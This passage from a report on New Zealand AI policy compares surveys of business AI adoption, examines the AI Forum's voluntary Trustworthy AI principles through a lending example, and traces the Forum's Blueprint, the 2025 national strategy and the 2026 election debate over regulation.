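The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. The Forum asked whether AI had made workers more efficient, yes or no. In MBIE's *Survey of Business Operations questionnaire*, managers say whether AI has increased, decreased or had no effect on productivity in the past 12 months, and can also answer "don't know". The extra options make it easier to report no gain. MBIE's definition of AI is unlikely to explain the lower rate of use, since it is broad and includes chatbots, image generators and recommendation software. The official survey has a much better sample, but like the Forum's, it relies on respondents' opinions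 and does not measure productivity directly.

The two surveys conflict less on jobs. A firm that replaces two clerks with software and hires two programmers has replaced workers without changing its overall employment, so it would answer "yes" to the Forum's question and "no effect" to MBIE's.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Datacom's *2026 State of AI Index* (2026) reports much higher use than MBIE does, with 91% of organisations using some form of AI, up from 87% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. The 91% can include organisations where a few people use a chatbot. The index also reports that 81% are still exploring or introducing AI, and that the share using it to transform their core operations fell from 8% to 4%.

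Surveys of small firms show how much the wording matters. In a survey of 501 decision-makers at firms with fewer than 50 full-time staff, commissioned by the lender Prospa, 59% said they used AI in some form, including 19% who were only experimenting, according to Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand small businesses adopt AI as hold-outs shrink*. The accounting software company MYOB found that 36% of small and medium-sized firms were "proactively" using AI, and 30% of those with one to five employees, as Bacudo (2026) reported in *New Zealand SMEs widen AI adoption gap, MYOB finds*. MBIE's survey leaves out most of these very small firms, so AI use across all New Zealand businesses is probably below 52%.

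All three companies' surveys show AI use rising from one survey to the next. This supports the Forum's claim that use was growing, but not its estimate of how fast.

Overseas research also suggests caution about the gains. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of businesses used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, but that AI's effects on employment and productivity were still small.

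A New Zealand study by Deloitte, commissioned by the telecommunications company 2degrees, looked at earnings instead of opinions about efficiency. Deloitte estimated that the average small or medium-sized firm using AI earned about $400,000 more in the 2025 financial year than a comparable firm without it, according to 2degrees' *AI moves from hype to hard results for Kiwi businesses*. For large businesses the difference was $59.1 million. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the higher earnings, because well-run and fast-growing firms may also be quicker to adopt it.

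### What the Forum's surveys are still good for

Stats NZ last ran its Business Operations Survey in 2023 and paused it in 2024. The Forum ran all three rounds of its own survey in the gap before MBIE's replacement, when official data was lacking. They record what interested organisations were doing with AI in those years and how they thought it was going.

The surveys are most useful for detail that a single rate of AI use leaves out. Marketing and administration were the most common uses in both of the first two rounds. The hiring question can also reveal an effect that the official employment figure may miss, because a firm that would have hired more people without AI may still report no change in its workforce. The small samples limit detailed breakdowns of the results, and in 2024 the researchers' chart left out industries with fewer than five respondents.

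In March 2025 the researchers added questions about Māori involvement after feedback from tangata whenua. About 39% of respondents said their organisation engaged with Māori when designing and developing AI, but only 5% did so "to a large degree". In addition, 28% included Māori voices in the process. Taiuru, who chairs the Forum's Māori panel, called the results promising but suspected that many organisations relied on individual Māori staff instead of consulting more widely. It is also unclear what "designing" AI meant to the 72% that used ready-made products.

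Better evidence on productivity may come from the official survey. MBIE and Stats NZ planned to add the responses to the Longitudinal Business Database, which combines government surveys with administrative records, and to give approved researchers access to them from December 2026. Researchers could then check whether firms that reported gains from AI went on to produce more per worker.

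## The Trustworthy AI principles and the Forum's part in national policy

The Forum began campaigning for a national AI strategy in 2018 and published five principles for trustworthy AI in March 2020. The principles are voluntary and leave most of the hard decisions to the organisations that use AI. The government published a strategy in July 2025, but it was less ambitious than the Forum's proposals and included no new funding.

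### How the Forum wrote the AI Principles

The Forum's Law, Society and Ethics working group wrote the principles. Its leaders were Frith Tweedie, then head of digital law at EY Law, and Sean Welsh, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury. Grace Abbott did much of the drafting and research.

The group looked for common themes in existing guidance. It drew on the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the Montréal Declaration, Singapore's proposed Model AI Governance Framework and principles from ITechLaw, an association of technology lawyers. It wanted something shorter and more relevant to New Zealand, and the five principles in the AI Forum's *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* (2020) fit on one page. They apply to everyone who designs, develops or uses AI:

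1. Fairness and justice: they must respect the law, human rights, the rights of Māori in Te Tiriti o Waitangi, democratic values, and equality and fairness.
2. Reliability, security and privacy: they must make sure that AI systems and their data are reliable, accurate and secure, protect privacy, and keep managing the risks.
3. Transparency: AI systems should be transparent, traceable, auditable and "generally explainable", so that people can understand and challenge the outcomes.
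4. Human oversight and accountability: they should keep an "appropriate level" of human oversight, and should not deploy harmful technology before settling who is accountable and liable.
5. Wellbeing: where appropriate, they should use AI to promote the wellbeing of people and the environment "as much as possible".

The wording gets weaker down the list. The first two principles use "must", the next two use "should", and the fifth adds "where appropriate". The wording is therefore strongest on matters that existing law largely covers, such as discrimination and privacy, and weaker on transparency and human oversight, where New Zealand has no AI-specific law.

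The local content is uneven in the same way. Te Tiriti, the Māori text of the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, comes under the first "must". The values of te ao Māori appear only in the fifth principle, at the end of a list of areas where AI might promote wellbeing. The group described Te Tiriti as a source of obligations for the government. The first principle also requires private companies to respect Māori rights under it, but doesn't specify what a company would have to do.

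### What the principles settle for a lender

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and the system refuses a larger share of Māori applicants than of others.

Under the first principle, the bank must obey anti-discrimination law, which already applies to it, and avoid "unjustly" excluding people. But every lender turns away people who seem unlikely to repay, so the bank still has to decide which refusals are unjust. It could approve the same share of each group, or refuse everyone above the same level of risk. If incomes differ between the groups, these rules will give different results, and the principle doesn't specify which to use.

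The second principle requires accuracy but sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't specify whether a system must be equally accurate for every group. A lending model could be accurate overall but less accurate for applicants from a group with few past loans in its data.

The transparency principle is more useful to the refused applicant, because under it the bank should make its decision possible to understand and challenge. However, the bank only has to explain the decision "to a degree appropriate to its use and potential risk profile", which could mean a specific reason for each applicant or a general list of the factors in the model. The principle doesn't specify who should hear the challenge.

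Human oversight could mean that a loan officer reviews every refusal or only a small sample each month. Even reviewing every case may achieve little. In March 2026, seven people at MBIE tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting ministers' replies to letters. Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that the AI made things up, but most reviewers accepted the first draft or made only minor edits. The fourth principle is firmer on liability, which the bank should settle before it starts using the system. If the bank bought the system, though, it and its supplier must agree on who is liable.

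The wellbeing principle could support either decision. Refusing a loan can protect someone from debt or stop a family from buying a home.

So the principles give the bank a useful list of questions but few answers. The working group acknowledged this when it called them a "first step" and hoped that detailed guidelines would follow.

### Enforcement, official use and the promised guidelines

Nothing enforces the AI Principles. They come with no audits, complaints process or penalties, and a company that ignores them loses nothing unless it also breaks the law.

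The working group largely conceded this. It wrote that self-regulation may fill gaps in the law but is "no substitution for democratically-mandated rules backed up by the force of law". Emma Naji, then the Forum's executive director, said in *AI Forum releases guidelines on development and use of AI* (Williams, 2020) that ethical commitments "are only valuable if they are implemented". The principles can therefore do little for the bank's customer where no law applies.

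Within months, the New Zealand government's *He Tūtohi Hātepe (Algorithm Charter) mō Aotearoa* (July 2020) listed the principles among six related tools and initiatives. The charter is a set of commitments for public agencies that use algorithms. The listing gave the principles some official recognition but did not require any agency to follow them.

The Charter is more specific. Agencies that sign it promise to name a contact for questions about algorithms, offer a way to challenge or appeal decisions, and explain what part humans play. They rate the likelihood and impact of harm, and must apply the Charter when the risk is high. Someone denied a benefit by a signatory agency would therefore have a clearer way to appeal than the bank's customer has under the AI Principles.

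The working group had hoped for practical guidelines covering each stage of an AI system's life, but these have arrived only in part. More than three and a half years later, in November 2023, the Forum launched its AI governance website. Callaghan Innovation's *New website brings together latest thinking on AI governance* (2023) described it as a "curated set of frameworks, tools, and approaches", which makes it more a collection of resources than a guide. The Forum's governance working group, which also dates from 2023, was still assembling a toolkit called "How to Do Responsible AI Governance" in 2026, according to the AI Forum.

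MBIE published its voluntary Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses alongside the national strategy in July 2025. The guidance covers matters such as procurement, privacy, data and human involvement in decisions, and it refers to the Forum's governance work.

### The campaign for a national strategy

By September 2019 the government had not acted on the Forum's 2018 call for a national AI strategy. In a press release published by Scoop, *Value of AI for wellbeing, sustainability and the economy* (2019), the Forum pointed out that twenty countries had launched such strategies in the previous three years.

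The government then started work on a strategy, with the Forum as its partner. *Introducing Aotearoa’s proposed AI cornerstones*, a Forum article with a summary supplied by MBIE, announced the project before the Forum's May 2021 summit and invited industry to discuss it there. David Clark, the minister for the digital economy, opened the summit and introduced the planned strategy. According to the Forum, Naji argued at the event that a country with little money to spend needed a plan to get the most from it.

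The Forum made the same case in its submissions. In November 2021 the AI Forum (2021) responded to the government's draft Digital Strategy for Aotearoa, whose themes were growth, trust and inclusion. It supported the plan but wanted skills, data and AI to be foundations for all three themes. This was one of several submissions it had made on its members' behalf.

The joint project did not lead to a published AI strategy. By December 2023 the Forum was planning a new working group for an "AI Strategy Reboot", according to its *Looking ahead to 2024*. Tom Maasland of the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts chaired the group.

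### The AI Blueprint

The group held an invitation-only workshop in May 2024 and published the AI Forum's *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* that July. The Forum wanted New Zealand to be a "world-leading hub for responsible AI innovation" by 2030. It organised the work under four headings: new opportunities, expanding existing capabilities, adoption and risk, and talent. It chose six sectors in consultation with the government: agriculture, construction and engineering, creative industries, education, the environment, and health.

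The Forum proposed to measure success partly by international rankings. For example, it wanted New Zealand to rise from 36th to the top 25 in the Global AI Index and from 49th to the top 30 in an index of governments' readiness for AI.

Its main tool was the "strategic statement of intent", in which a company, university or agency would set out its current AI work and plans for the next five to ten years. The Forum suggested starting with technology companies such as AWS, Google and Microsoft. It hoped the statements would create momentum "without requiring significant government investment", and saw each signing as a chance for a media event.

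This was a weak tool because a company could sign a statement describing what it already planned to do, and the Forum proposed no penalty for failing to do it. It also gave publicity to large AI suppliers, including AWS, which had an employee on the Blueprint's steering committee. By stressing how little the plan would cost the government, the Forum made it easier for ministers to offer no money.

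The AI Forum's *AI Blueprint 2025 Update* (2025), published in January, claimed "remarkable progress". The main achievements it listed were supporting the government's work on a strategy, forming partnerships and raising awareness. None of these shows that AI use or its benefits had grown. The Forum was still "engaging with" large organisations about their statements and named none that had signed.

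The update also reversed one of the Forum's own survey results. It said that 71% of organisations reported less need to hire because of AI, but the September 2024 survey had found that 29% did and 71% did not.

### What the government gave

MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ended New Zealand's position as the only OECD country without a published AI strategy. It promised a "light-touch and principles-based" approach and concentrated on getting businesses to use AI. It differs from the Blueprint on most points:

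| Subject | What the Forum proposed in 2024 | What the government offered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | A world-leading hub for responsible AI innovation | "Sophisticated adopters" of AI built elsewhere |
| Sectors | Work in six priority sectors | Examples of successful companies, but no sector plans |
| Research | More investment, and "sandboxes" for trying out new products | Existing research funds and tax credits, and no sandboxes |
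| Skills | Changes to education, retraining and incentives for scarce roles | General tertiary funding, existing courses and help for business mentors |
| Risk | Guardrails, data standards and attention to Te Tiriti | Existing law, the OECD's principles and voluntary guidance |
| Progress | Rankings and surveys | No numerical targets |

The most important difference is in ambition. The Forum had warned against "becoming mere consumers of technology developed for overseas audiences". MBIE replied, in effect, that building large AI models costs too much for a small country and that New Zealand would gain faster by adapting other countries' models. MBIE is probably right about the largest models, but the Forum had not asked for one. The Forum's plan covered start-ups, research and exports as well as adoption.

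MBIE adopted the OECD's principles as its ethical framework and did not mention the Forum's. The two sets overlap heavily because the Forum had drawn on the OECD's work, but only the Forum's principles refer to Te Tiriti and te ao Māori. MBIE discussed Māori data and cultural property in a case study without mentioning Te Tiriti.

Much of what the strategy lists was already under way. Alistair Knott, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington who had commented on drafts of the AI Principles, doubted that the strategy's 15% research tax credit was new (Knott, in *NZ’s AI Strategy*). MBIE's own text shows he was right to doubt this, since it includes figures for spending on AI projects under the credit from 2019.

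The science minister, Shane Reti, told Cabinet in *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) that MBIE's business guidance would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important". He said a published strategy would help attract foreign capital and help New Zealand in overseas rankings, many of which check whether a country has one. The strategy had no immediate financial implications.

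### Why the government relies on existing law

Reti defended the light-touch approach by arguing that privacy, consumer and human rights law already applies to any technology, including AI, and that the government can update it when evidence shows a problem. The minister also argued that businesses know best how to use AI in their own work, and MBIE added that they invest more readily when they expect stable rules. Cabinet had agreed in June 2024 to prefer this approach to a separate AI law, and Reti now proposed that New Zealand's rules be no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries.

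In a comment that Reti included in the paper, the Privacy Commissioner accepted that New Zealand did not yet need a specific AI law but objected to the rest of the argument. The Commissioner had seen no analysis of where existing rules worked and where they fell short, and wanted the Privacy Act updated. In one international survey, four out of five New Zealanders did not think current regulation of AI was adequate.

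This objection is strong because relying on existing law works only if the government looks for gaps and fills them, and Reti's paper proposed no changes to legislation. Many of the outside groups that MBIE consulted also wanted more government intervention and investment. The Forum gave a "range of views", and Reti described the response to the strategy as positive on balance.

The AI Forum publicly welcomed the strategy as a "stake in the ground" and took some credit for years of advocacy. It hoped for further steps on accessibility, education and training, but did not complain about the lack of money or the lower ambition. This was a mild response, given that the strategy left out most of the Forum's proposals. The Forum also worked with MBIE on a map of New Zealand's AI organisations, which appears with the web version of MBIE's *New Zealand's AI Strategy* (2025).

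### The argument over regulation in 2026

The Forum's position changed only slightly. In May 2026 the Forum launched a new Blueprint, which added international links as a fifth heading and public trust and sustainability as priorities. The Blueprint supported "responsible governance and regulation" that avoided "unnecessary barriers". The Forum's announcement did not call for an AI-specific law or a government AI office.

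Speakers at the Forum's summit that September were more critical. *Aotearoa AI Summit 2026 Notes*, an attendee's account, lists among the key messages that the light-touch approach "isn't working" (Kennedy, 2026). Kennedy also heard repeated calls for national leadership like Australia's. Reuben Davidson, Labour's technology spokesperson, criticised the government for having no long-term plan for retraining and no budget for AI in the public service. Davidson was campaigning for an election two months away, and the Forum did not adopt these views by giving Labour a platform.

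A week later, several academics called for a national AI office or institute (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*). It would coordinate government, universities, industry and civil society, and represent New Zealand in international talks. Knott argued that the country needed such a body to take a proper part in those talks. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, wanted more attention to harm that AI was already causing, such as sexualised deepfakes. Andrew Lensen, who led the Forum's surveys, thought that New Zealanders should be "critical and responsible adopters". This is close to the government's idea of a nation of adopters, but Lensen regarded public distrust as healthy, while Reti had presented it to Cabinet as a challenge to overcome.

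Labour had already proposed such an office on 9 September, the second day of the summit. In *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, Labour promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, an online safety regulator and a system for paying creators whose work AI companies use. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), it argued that the light-touch approach "leaves too many decisions to the Big Tech companies". Labour also promised that a person would remain accountable for government decisions about access to services, but that would not help the bank's customer because it doesn't cover private lenders. RNZ reported that Davidson could not say what the plan would cost.

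News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) describes the other parties' positions. The governing National Party kept the 2025 strategy and opposed a separate AI office. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, told RNZ that New Zealand should be "fast followers of good practice" and warned against regulating for hypothetical problems. Its coalition partner ACT wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas. The Greens went further than Labour, proposing public registers of government AI systems, a right to challenge decisions made with AI, and an AI office that would grow into an independent commission.

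The election on 7 November left Labour unable to carry out its plan at the head of a left-wing government. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven, according to MacManus (2026) in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* Even with Opportunity's support, the left could not form a government. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needed Opportunity's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

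Talks were still going on at the start of December, and Oliver (2026) wrote in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that a new government was unlikely before the new year. The light-touch approach will probably survive if National leads that government, but a coalition agreement could still change it.

MBIE has applied similar reasoning to its own staff. In March 2026 it dropped work on an internal AI policy to "normalise" the technology and manage it through existing oversight, Pennington reported. Staff and their union had made almost 90 submissions, which raised concerns including a "lack of consideration" of Māori data sovereignty and Te Tiriti.
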